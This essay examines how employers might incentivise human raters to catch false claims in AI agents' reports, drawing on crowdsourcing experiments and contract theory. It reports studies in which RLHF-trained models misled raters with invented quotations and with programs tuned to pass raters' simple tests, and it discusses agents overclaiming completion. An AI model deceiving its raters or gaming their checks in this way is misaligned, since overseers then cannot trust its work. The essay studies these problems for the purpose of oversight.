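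The formula can be used to roughly estimate the bonus needed to get a rater to read a transcript carefully. Suppose careful reading takes $10 worth of the rater's time, and the bonus depends on giving the right verdict on one gold report. Half of the gold reports contain a false claim, so a rater who approves everything has a 50% chance of earning the bonus. If careful reading raises that chance to 80%, the bonus has to exceed $33 to make reading worthwhile. If the evidence is so obscure that careful reading raises it only to 55%, the bonus has to exceed $200.

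Gold items are also only a fraction of the work. If one report in five is gold and the rater can't tell which, the rater has to read all five to be sure of reading the gold one. In the easier case, the bonus for each gold report then has to exceed about $167, and the employer would pay a careful rater bonuses averaging about $27 per report across all reports. The fear of losing base pay or future work would lower these amounts, as it seems to have done on Mechanical Turk, but a bonus of a few dollars is unlikely to persuade a rater to do half an hour of reading they would otherwise skip.

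### Searching for an unknown number of targets

A rater checking a long agent report has to decide when to stop looking, since there may be no false claims or a dozen. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues studied this kind of problem at Amazon in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every human face in a photograph. They used 140 photographs, ten for each number of faces from 1 to 14.

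The researchers scored the work by comparing each worker's boxes with the correct ones. The score for a face is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together, and a missed face scores zero. The average over all faces gives an accuracy score out of 100. In the baseline condition, workers earned 16 cents for a photograph with up to seven faces and 44 cents for one with more. The accuracy score and recall both fell as the number of faces rose. Recall is the share of faces that workers found, and corresponds to the hit rate.

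Hettiachchi and colleagues suspected that fixed pay and mental overload were to blame, and tested five remedies. One of these, splitting the task, had two versions.

| Condition | What changed | Accuracy score | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fixed pay within two size groups | 73.7 | 183 |
| Pay per instance | 4 cents for each face in the photograph, set in advance | 69.1 | 227 |
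| Post-task bonus | 4 cents guaranteed, the rest paid later for each correct face | 59.5 | 243 |
| Splitting the task, faces marked by other workers | Up to three marked faces per job | 71.7 | 614 |
| Splitting the task, faces marked from the answer key | Up to three marked faces per job | 67.5 | 558 |
| Successive workers | Each could add up to three faces, fix earlier boxes or declare the photograph finished | 55.6 | 164 |
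| Visible gold | Feedback after about one photograph in five | 75.5 | 168 |

Only visible gold beat the baseline. Most of the other remedies made the work significantly worse, and the version of the split task that relied on other workers' marks made no significant difference.

The poor result for the post-task bonus doesn't show that bonuses in general reduce accuracy, because Hettiachchi and colleagues had moved most of the normal pay into the bonus. Someone who boxed 12 faces was sure of only a few cents. They argue that workers were unwilling to do a lot of work without guaranteed pay. That may be right, but these workers took longer on average than those in the baseline, so they don't seem to have simply cut corners. When paid per instance, workers could see which photographs paid most and did those first. If an employer paid raters by transcript length, they might likewise pick the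 long transcripts, without necessarily reading them any better.

The failure of successive workers is a warning for employers who plan to have a second rater check the first one's verdicts. Hettiachchi and colleagues could not fully explain the failure, but they suggest that some workers may have mistaken the job for a simple check and declared photographs finished too early. A second rater who sees "no false claims found" on a report might make the same mistake.

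Workers saw the visible gold feedback immediately after submitting a photograph. It showed how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes matched no face, a score for each correct box, and the right answer next to their own. The 1.8-point gain took no extra time, which suggests that the feedback did more than persuade people to slow down. It may have taught them what counted as a face or how tightly to draw the boxes. It may also have changed who did the work, because many workers left after a few photographs when they met the quality checks.

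### When to give feedback, and what should follow it

Hettiachchi and colleagues then tested variants of visible gold. Workers scored 75.5 whether they got all the gold items at the start or spread evenly through the work. But when the gold came at the start, quality declined as workers went on, as it did in the baseline, while evenly spread gold kept it steady.

A third schedule combined the two. It placed gold items at Fibonacci positions (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on) for the first 50 photographs, then used one in every twenty. It scored 75.7 and also kept quality steady. Over 100 photographs, it required 11 gold items instead of 20.

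In all three variants, workers who did badly got a warning that they might lose access to future tasks. To see whether a reward would work better, Hettiachchi and colleagues replaced the warning with a bonus for staying above an accuracy threshold. The bonus was 8 or 22 cents per photograph, half the baseline pay. The bonus group scored 74.7 and the warning group 75.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is the study's most direct comparison of a bonus with another consequence, and it gives employers no reason to prefer the bonus.

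The final version combined several changes. A banner showed each worker's current accuracy and performance tier, and higher tiers earned bonuses. Anyone who failed a gold item got another one immediately. Workers who failed three in a row and had a low average were excluded from the task. The score rose to 79.3, which is 5.6 points (about 7.5%) above the baseline. Most of the improvement came on the photographs with the most faces, where the original problem had been worst.

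Because Hettiachchi and colleagues introduced these changes together, they can't show how much each one contributed. Excluding the weakest workers would raise the average even if nobody improved. That may be good enough for an employer with thousands of applicants, but it helps much less if the raters are a few dozen specialists who are hard to replace. Some groups were small, with only 24 workers in the baseline, and each worker chose how many photographs to label, so a few who labeled many could have shifted a result.

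The score also leaves out false alarms, such as a box drawn around a tree, because it averages only over real faces. Workers learned about such boxes from the feedback, so they had some reason to avoid them, but the published scores do not show whether false alarms went up or down.

Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, measured false alarms in a similar search task. Workers looked at graphs of a star's brightness and marked the brief dips that a passing planet would cause. Of the 1,000 graphs, 250 contained simulated dips and the rest had none. Mao and colleagues paid one group per mark, one per graph and one per minute, regardless of accuracy. They adjusted the rates so that hourly earnings were similar, at $4.80 to $5.58.

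| Paid for | Marks per graph | Share of marks that were right | Share of dips found | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mark | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 28 |
| Each graph | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 21 |
| Each minute | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 35 |

Workers paid per mark made about 40% more marks than those on the other two schemes, and more of their marks were wrong. Workers paid per graph hurried and found the fewest dips. Workers paid by the minute did best on both measures overall, although those paid per mark found more dips on the hardest graphs. Mao and colleagues set limits to stop abuse, including a warning and then an automatic exit for anyone who stopped working for three minutes.

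These schemes have close equivalents in rating. A flat fee per report encourages speed, and a bounty for every flag encourages false alarms. Hourly pay at least removes the penalty for reading slowly, and an employer could add a bonus or visible gold to it. In this study, workers spent over 60% more time on each graph when paid per minute instead of per graph, without any test of accuracy.

### From typos and faces to transcripts

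Checking a completion claim can be like proofreading. If the claim is that all the tests passed but one line of the transcript shows a failure, a rater who keeps reading will reach that line and probably recognise what it means. A bonus can help raters catch such false claims, because they miss them by skipping the middle of the transcript.

Other claims, like a recording in a heavy accent, are hard to judge even for a rater who tries. In the database session that Yang and colleagues describe, the rater had to realise that a setup routine was discarding commands because each block began with a comment. Someone who doesn't know how such routines work could study the code for an hour and still approve the report. In the *DiscoveryAgent* test, four people with up to an hour each and no way to query the full record found one planted error between them. A bonus would probably have made them search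 longer with no more success. Money spent on training or a better way to search the record might achieve more.

An employer can find out which kind of claim is more common by adapting the pilot that Ho and colleagues propose. Raters would judge gold reports for a flat fee, and the employer would compare time spent with the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The employer needs both rates because raters who spend longer on a report may just find more to complain about. Slow raters may also be more skilled, so the employer would do better to assign the time at random, for example by paying for 15 minutes on some reports and 45 on others. The employer should break down the results by type of claim, because a bonus might help raters detect unread files but not subtle faults in code.

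Even where effort helps, the size of the bonus effect on Mechanical Turk is a poor guide to its size among skilled raters. Tasks in the experiments by Ho and colleagues lasted 8.8 minutes on average, and the $1 bonus was twice the base pay. The same ratio for an hour of skilled work could mean a bonus of $100 or more on every report. It is not known whether raters respond to the ratio, the absolute amount or the implied hourly rate. Skilled contractors who already spend most of an hour on an item, as OpenAI's typically did, may also have less extra effort to give, and the fear of dismissal gives them a strong incentive even without a bonus.

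People can also respond to pay differently on longer jobs. Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2013), in *When 3+1 > 4*, hired 266 people for jobs that lasted hours rather than minutes. Paying an above-market wage from the start did not increase effort, but an unexpected raise after people accepted the job did, and the effect lasted until the job ended. On Ho and colleagues' image task, a surprise payment worked no better than the same amount announced in advance. People on longer jobs may be more inclined to return a favour, but an employer can't keep surprising the same raters. Neither team tested accuracy bonuses on hour-long searches.

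Nobody had designed the typos or faces to look convincing either, whereas a false completion claim appears in fluent, confident prose. That difficulty is closer to the one faced by raters who earned bonuses for judging a model trained to win approval. Research on people working with AI has not filled the gap. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI help. Of the 88 that described their pay, 47 combined base pay with a bonus, but researchers usually gave no reason for the amounts.

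Visible gold would be easier to transfer than a particular bonus, because the employer can show a rater the false sentence and the passage that contradicts it, much as Hettiachchi and colleagues displayed the correct boxes. But feedback would arrive slowly. If one item in five is gold, someone labelling faces at three minutes per photograph gets a gold item about every 15 minutes, while a rater who takes an hour per report would get one about every five hours. On the Fibonacci schedule, five of the rater's first eight reports would be gold, so the employer would spend most of the first day's pay on reports whose verdicts it already knew.

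## Paid raters judging a model trained to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid raters extra for correct judgments and showed them the work of language models before and after training to win approval. Despite the extra pay, raters approved many more of the wrong outputs after the models had this training. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Critics have since found serious faults in how the team trained its models, but these faults weaken the paper's claim about training much more than its evidence about raters.

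### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The rater saw the passage, the question, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words, or fifteen minutes of ordinary reading), so raters had to search for the relevant part, as they would in a transcript.

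In the programming task, the rater had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork, a site for freelancers, for the reading task and 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, for the programming task. After everyone had judged ten practice items, the team dropped reading raters who were very inaccurate, especially those who blindly agreed with the model, and programming raters who cheated or were very careless. The results therefore come from the 35 reading raters and 10 programming raters who passed this screening.

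### A pay rule that favoured certainty

On reading questions, raters earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise. On programs, pay also depended on their stated confidence. A correct judgment earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%, while an incorrect one earned $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%. Answering "unsure", which counted as 50% confidence, earned $2.

If *p* is the chance that the rater's verdict is right, the expected pay is 1 + 8*p* dollars at 100% confidence, 2 + 2*p* at 75%, and 2 for "unsure".

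| Stated confidence | Real chance of being right: 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 | $5.80 | $7.00 | $8.20 |
| 75% | $3.00 | $3.20 | $3.50 | $3.80 |
| Unsure | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Claiming certainty always pays best on average. A rater with no idea whether a program works can expect $5 for a confident guess but only $2 for saying they don't know.

A proper scoring rule avoids this. A scoring rule rewards forecasters based on the probability they stated and what turned out to be true. It is proper if forecasters can expect the highest score by stating the probability they really believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability lowers their expected score. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a strictly proper rule for people who judged debates. A judge's score was the logarithm of the probability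 they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each turn the debate lasted.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and a judge believes the first is right with probability *q* but reports *p*. Leaving out the charge for turns, which doesn't depend on the report, the expected score is

*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The expected score is highest when *p* equals *q*. With natural logarithms, a judge who is 60% sure can expect a score of −0.67 for reporting 60% and −1.85 for reporting 99%. The logarithm penalizes a confident mistake heavily, whereas under Wen and colleagues' rule such a mistake costs only a dollar more than admitting ignorance.

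Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule "is not a proper scoring rule". They wanted to discourage raters from choosing 50%, and warn readers not to treat the confidence labels as true probabilities. An employer who copied the rule could not use stated confidence to decide which verdicts to audit. But raters don't seem to have exploited it fully. After the model was trained, most of the additional wrong approvals of programs came at 75% confidence, even though claiming 100% would have paid more.

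Paying raters to report their confidence honestly can also weaken their incentive to work hard. Suppose the programming raters had instead earned $7.50 if right and nothing if wrong at 100% confidence, $7 or $2 at 75%, and $5 for "unsure". On average, "unsure" would pay best below a 60% chance of being right, and 100% would pay best above 80%. But a rater whose work raised their accuracy from a pure guess to 90% would gain only $1.75 per program, compared with $3.20 under the actual rule. A rater could also collect $5 every time by answering "unsure" without checking the program.

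One way to limit that problem is to pay raters nothing for guessing. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes bonuses under which a judge who guesses and always claims complete confidence earns nothing on average. Claiming complete confidence is the best choice only when the judge is at least 70% likely to be right.

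### Wrong answers became more convincing

Wen and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), each with a different source of reward. Each reading model got its reward from a reward model, which predicts people's verdicts. One reward model was trained on human judgments of answers and arguments like those in the task, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' replies. The programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests.

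In each setting, raters judged the model's outputs for the same 250 questions before and after training. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and no rater saw the same question twice. To compare approval of wrong outputs fairly, the team used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
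|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters rejected, fell by 18.3 percentage points on programs, from about 70% to 52%. In the first reading setting it fell from 59% to 35%. Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 points across the three settings, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

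Raters missed more errors after the model was trained, though they had not stopped trying. On reading questions they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for at least 71% of raters in every setting, so a few gullible people did not produce the result. In the first reading setting, raters did worse than chance after training. At their error rate of 58.5%, a rater earns an average of $2.12 per question, while tossing a coin would earn $2.25.

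Invented evidence was one reason raters accepted wrong answers. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater agreed, citing the statistics. The rater could check the passage, but would have had to search all of it to show that the quotations were missing. Showing that an agent never opened a file presents the same difficulty.

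### Programs that passed the raters' tests

In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate this habit in training, the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, meaning the two that programs from the untrained model passed most often. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 correlation between different raters' verdicts.

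The model was trained without access to the tests that raters would later write. In the examples that Wen and colleagues examined, its faulty programs still passed all three to five of those tests, while the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first. In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's version was more convincing because it handled the simple cases that raters tried, although it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's version passed 58.3%.

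The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read because they had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on their tests instead. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

A larger bonus might have led the rater to run a sixth simple test, which the program would probably have passed as well. The rater needed a different kind of test to catch the fault, and instructions or feedback are more likely than money to lead to one. For a bonus to help, extra effort must improve the rater's answer, which is less likely when training has tuned the output to pass the checks people usually make.

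Better verdicts could still help indirectly, by changing what the model learns. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. Raters of the resulting programs also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. A bonus that improved the ratings used in training might therefore make a later model's errors easier to catch, but Wen and colleagues did not test that.

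### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a side effect of standard training, with no deliberate push towards deception. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this after examining the code and rerunning part of the experiment. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the setup made misleading answers almost the only way to succeed.

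During training on the reading task, the code showed the model only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it rated 86 to 89% of them as lacking enough information to settle the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. When the shortened passage did not settle the question, the model could therefore improve its score only by being more persuasive.

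Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose to about 70% as the reward increased.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues cut the text again but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise as accuracy fell. The missing text clearly prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, although the original pattern also depended on the older language model, the prompts or both.

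Wen and colleagues reply that they meant the reward to be flawed, because real raters with little time cannot check long passages either. They neither prompted the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They add that widely used training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that companies without the largest computing budgets may do the same.

This is a fair defence of studying flawed supervision, but a weaker defence of calling the setup standard. The human raters could at least search the passage, but the reward model could not. A developer who noticed that a model could not see most of the text it was being asked about would normally fix the problem.

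The reading results therefore no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The programming result is less affected. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment. They also did not repeat the human study in any setting, so nobody knows how often raters would approve the repaired model's wrong answers.

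Raters whom the team had screened, and paid more for being right, approved between 48 and 70% of the wrong outputs from the trained models. Faulty training may be why those outputs were persuasive, but the mistakes still count because the raters had to judge the outputs either way, just as OpenAI's reviewers had to find bugs that contractors had planted. Even before the disputed training, the raters approved 30% of the wrong programs and over 40% of the wrong reading answers. But the size of the increase may be a poor guide to models that developers train more carefully.

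### Whether higher stakes make people check

Every rater in Wen and colleagues' study received accuracy pay, so the study cannot show what effect it had. Raters on a flat fee might have approved more wrong answers, or just as many. Experiments that vary the stakes help fill this gap. They usually measure overreliance, the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept, which corresponds to 100% minus the hit rate.

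Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe when accepting an AI's answer is the rational choice. A person who cares only about pay and effort should accept it whenever

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*)

The first two terms are the chances that the AI and the person would be right, *λ* is the cost of working out the answer, *γ* is the reward for being right and *β* is the penalty for being wrong. On Wen and colleagues' reading questions, a right judgment paid $1.50 more than a wrong one. If raters value their time at $10 an hour, three minutes of checking costs them 50 cents, so it pays only if it makes a right judgment at least 33 percentage points more likely. Raters used the full time anyway, perhaps because they took pride in the work or wanted to keep the job.

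Raising the reward should therefore reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 114 people who had to find the true exit of a large maze. An AI suggested one of four exits and was usually right. Each person earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger.

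But making errors easier to see reduced overreliance more than twice as much as the fifty-fold increase in pay did, on the scale of the team's statistical models. When the AI's proposed route appeared on the maze, people could follow it and notice where it crossed a wall. In a separate exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. Written directions for the same route did not help. For completion claims, the closest equivalent to the drawn route would be a link from each sentence in the report to the relevant lines of the transcript.

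*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that is much closer to real rating work. Online workers checked facts in sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. A bonus doubled a rater's hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. On a set of difficult sentences, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Raters who also saw search results and quotations gathered by an AI did no better with the bonus (72.4%) than without it (73.3%).

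The one sign that the bonus helped came from sentences that the AI fact-checker had misjudged, which were also harder for people. On these, unaided raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus, but the difference only just reached statistical significance and was one of several comparisons. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the same bonus.

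The bonus's 80% accuracy threshold may have weakened the incentive to check carefully. A rater who is right two-thirds of the time has about a 35% chance of reaching 80% over six ratings, but only about an 11% chance over 25. So the bonus favoured rating fewer items, whether or not the rater used the extra time to check them. Raters did slow down when offered a bonus.

Shaw and Nave reported a larger effect in 2026, from a study of 450 people solving reasoning problems with an AI chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, this group rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group with neither pay nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were not simply more suspicious.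 But the study always combined pay with feedback, and the feedback may have caused most of the difference by showing people how often the chatbot was wrong.

Money has less effect when people don't realise they might be wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure visual details in films, with advice from an AI that was almost always wrong. In three of their experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and could answer "I don't know" at no cost. Among people with AI advice, these incentives raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points, to between 14 and 17%.

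At that accuracy, answering loses money. In the first of these experiments, people with both AI advice and stakes lost an average of about 6 cents per question, yet they chose "I don't know" only 2% of the time. Their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, so answering looked profitable to them. In the next experiment, reminding people of the stakes before every question raised the rate of "I don't know" answers to 8%, compared with 41% among people who had the same stakes but no AI. These participants couldn't consult the film, whereas a rater can open the transcript. But a rater already convinced by a report may see no reason to open it, even for a large bonus.

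An employer might try to solve this by paying people to check for themselves. Holstein and colleagues tested that idea with 180 people who identified objects in distorted photographs. Participants could accept an AI's label or choose their own, and the maximum payout was the same in every group.

| Pay for a correct label | AI's label accepted | Accuracy | Chose "solve it myself" but gave the AI's label |
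|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pence either way | 50.5% | 64.3% | 17.3% |
| 3 pence, plus 3 for solving it alone | 13.0% | 63.2% | 45.4% |
| 3 pence, plus 6 for solving it alone when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 31.8% |

The bonus for solving every item alone cut open reliance on the AI by about three-quarters, but accuracy fell slightly. Many people chose the option to solve the problem themselves and then entered the AI's label. Some of these matches were honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they chose this option to collect the bonus even when they agreed with the AI. The targeted bonus worked better, particularly on photographs where people tend to outperform the AI. Accuracy on those rose from 49.9% to 57.3%.

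For completion claims, the first bonus is like paying raters extra to open the transcript. They could open it, scroll to the end and approve the report as before. Targeting the bonus at doubtful reports would waste less money, but the employer would need to know which reports are doubtful. The AI's confidence is a poor guide to that when it makes false claims confidently.

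## A bonus for passing hidden gold items in preference labelling

An employer who doesn't know which reports are doubtful can hide gold items throughout the work and pay a bonus to raters who get enough of them right. Two papers by overlapping teams analyse this arrangement for preference labelling, in which annotators read two AI answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) compares ways of monitoring and paying annotators. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory, explains how to choose gold items and reports a small experiment with paid annotators.

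Choosing between two short answers is much quicker than checking an agent's report. Careful people often disagree about which answer is better, whereas a transcript usually shows whether a completion claim is true. But in both jobs the employer sees only the rater's verdict and has to guess how much work went into it.

### The company, the annotator and the pass mark

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (here the company) wants careful work, and the agent (the annotator) decides how careful to be. Being careful takes time and concentration. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) explains that the company can't pay for effort directly because it can't observe it. The company can only announce how pay will depend on results, and the annotator then weighs the expected pay against the effort required, as in Ho and colleagues' formula.

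Liu, Wang and colleagues measure care by *η*, the share of items that the annotator handles properly. The annotator answers the rest at random. If careful handling always gives the right answer on gold items, the expected score on them is (1 + *η*)/2, so someone who is careful 80% of the time scores 90% on average. Few raters of completion claims would guess at random, but if half the gold reports are false, a rater who approves everything scores 50%, the same as the average for random guessing.

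The company checks *n* gold items and pays as follows:

- *W*₀, the base pay, if the annotator gets fewer than *k* of them right
- *W*₀ + *W*ᵦ, the base pay plus a bonus, if the annotator gets at least *k* right

The annotator chooses *η* to maximize

*G*(*W*₀) + [*G*(*W*₀ + *W*ᵦ) − *G*(*W*₀)] × Pr(at least *k* right | *η*) − *E*(*η*)

*G* is how much the annotator values money, and *E* is how much they dislike effort. Both teams assume annotators are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a guaranteed payment to a gamble with the same average payout.

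Suppose the bonus is $100, the pass mark is 80%, and each percentage point of accuracy above 50% costs the annotator $2 worth of effort. For simplicity, assume the annotator values every dollar equally. The table shows the accuracy, to the nearest percentage point, that leaves the annotator best off.

| Gold items | Needed to pass | Annotator's best accuracy | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance of missing it if accuracy stayed at 89% |
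|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 89% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 80 | 86% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 320 | 84% | 1.4% | Less than 1 in 10 million |

With 25 gold items, an annotator can lose the bonus through a few unlucky mistakes, and so has reason to aim well above the pass mark. With 400, luck matters less and a smaller margin is enough. The company therefore pays for sixteen times as many gold items but gets slightly worse work. To keep the annotator at 89% accuracy, it would have to raise the pass mark to about 85%.

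Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that as the company adds gold items, the chance of wrongly denying the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), because annotators respond to better measurement by cutting their safety margin. The last column shows the exponential decline that ordinary statistics would predict if effort were fixed. Raising the pass mark to hold effort steady doesn't restore the exponential rate, because the mark has to rise to just below the effort the company wants.

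The proof is based on how much a slight gain in accuracy raises an annotator's chance of a bonus. Plotted against accuracy, this benefit forms a bell-shaped curve centred close to the pass mark, because an annotator far from the mark is almost certain to fail or pass either way. More gold items make the curve taller and narrower. The annotator stops improving once the benefit no longer justifies further effort, which happens at a distance of order √(log *n* / *n*) above the pass mark. The remaining chance of failure there gives the 1/√(*n* log *n*) rate.

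Liu, Wang and colleagues note, citing earlier work by other economists, that the exponential rate does hold if annotators can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort. A continuous choice seems more realistic for raters, because besides reading a whole transcript or skipping it, they can stop halfway or read four reports in five.

To calculate a safety margin like this, an annotator would have to know the pass mark, the number of gold items and how much their own accuracy depends on effort. New raters know little of this, though they may learn more from seeing which months they get the bonus. Neither team tested whether annotators behave this way. The typo experiments on Mechanical Turk offer some indirect support, since workers given a fixed target seemed to treat reaching it as enough.

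### Pay that rises with measured quality

Employers can also pay more for each additional correct answer. Kaur and colleagues list this and the threshold bonus as two ways to tie pay to performance. In the simplest version, which Liu, Wang and colleagues call a linear contract, annotators earn a fixed amount plus a multiple of the share of gold items they get right.

They compare the contracts by the company's shortfall, which is how much less the company gains under a contract than it would if it could see the annotator's care directly and pay for the right amount of it. The shortfall arises because annotators dislike risk. Even a careful annotator sometimes misses a bonus through bad luck, so the company has to pay enough extra to make the job worth taking.

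Under a linear contract, annotators lose less pay to bad luck, because one unlucky answer never costs them the whole bonus. Suppose an annotator with 90% accuracy earns $1 for each percentage point of measured accuracy. Chance typically moves their pay by about $6 in either direction with 25 gold items, and by about $3 with 100. The cost of bearing small risks is roughly proportional to the variance, the square of these amounts, so using four times as many items cuts that cost to a quarter.

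| Contract | Order of the shortfall | *n* = 25 | *n* = 100 | Reduction from 25 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold bonus | 1/√(*n* log *n*) | 0.11 | 0.047 | 2.4 times |
| Linear pay | 1/*n* | 0.040 | 0.010 | 4 times |

These figures leave out the constants that multiply each formula, which depend on how annotators value money and effort. They show how quickly each shortfall shrinks, but not which contract is better at 25 items or by how much. Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that no other contract's shortfall can shrink faster than 1/*n*.

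The shortfall may be small. In one of their simulations, with invented functions for the value of good data and the cost of effort, linear pay based on 100 items comes within about 0.04% of the company's ideal payoff. If annotators are indifferent to risk, a suitable linear contract has no shortfall, however few items the company checks. Raters who earn many small bonuses over a year might be close to indifferent, because good and bad luck would largely cancel out. Their employer would probably gain more by improving the gold items than by improving the pay formula.

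But linear pay gives the company less control over quality, as Liu, Cai and colleagues point out. With a pass mark, annotators know what standard the company expects and have to stay near it to earn the bonus. Under linear pay, each annotator stops when one more correct answer is no longer worth the effort, and the company doesn't know where that point is. Linear pay would also reward a rater who approves every report, unless the employer paid only for accuracy above 50%.

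The number of gold items is a more serious constraint for completion claims. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred. If each report takes half an hour, a rater would spend about 12 hours on 25 gold reports and 50 hours on 100. If one report in five were gold, reaching 100 would take about six weeks of full-time work, so any bonus based on that many would arrive long after the work it rewarded.

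### When real false claims are rare

An employer could avoid making gold items by paying for accuracy on a random sample of ordinary work. But audits deter skimming less when false claims are rare, and Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying for accuracy has the same weakness. In their model, people can either check an AI's output or accept it unchecked. With a fixed payment for each correct output, the pay needed to keep people checking grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More elaborate formulas based on accuracy can only slow this growth.

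They propose that the company deliberately plant errors in a random share of items, *ρ*, and pay a bonus, *b*, for each planted error that the person corrects. A person who cares only about expected pay then increases effort, *e*, until

*ρ* × *b* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

The left side is the expected extra bonus from a little more effort, where *q*(*e*) is the chance of catching an error. The right side is the cost of that effort. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the equation, so the incentive remains even if the AI almost never makes a mistake.

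Suppose that catching a share *e* of false claims costs a rater $10 × *e*² in effort per report, and the employer wants the rater to catch 80%. If 37% of reports contain a false claim, the employer has to pay about $43 for every correct verdict. If only 1.8% do, the payment rises to about $890. Planting a false claim in one report in ten and paying $160 for each one caught gives the same incentive and costs the employer an average of $12.80 per report.

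But a rater could collect all of those $160 bonuses by flagging every report. Yin, Su and Li avoid this problem by assuming that people correct the AI's mistakes and never introduce new ones. With real raters, the employer would also need gold reports with no false claims and deductions for false alarms, which would raise the cost.

The scheme also works only if people can't tell which errors the company planted. Yin, Su and Li suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected, and mixing the two to make them harder to recognise. An employer can create false completion claims to use as gold items in similar ways, by editing honest reports or selecting overclaims that occurred naturally. Yin, Su and Li's experiments used existing survey and protein data with simulated annotators, so they show what the scheme would achieve if people behaved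 as the model assumes.

### Choosing the gold items

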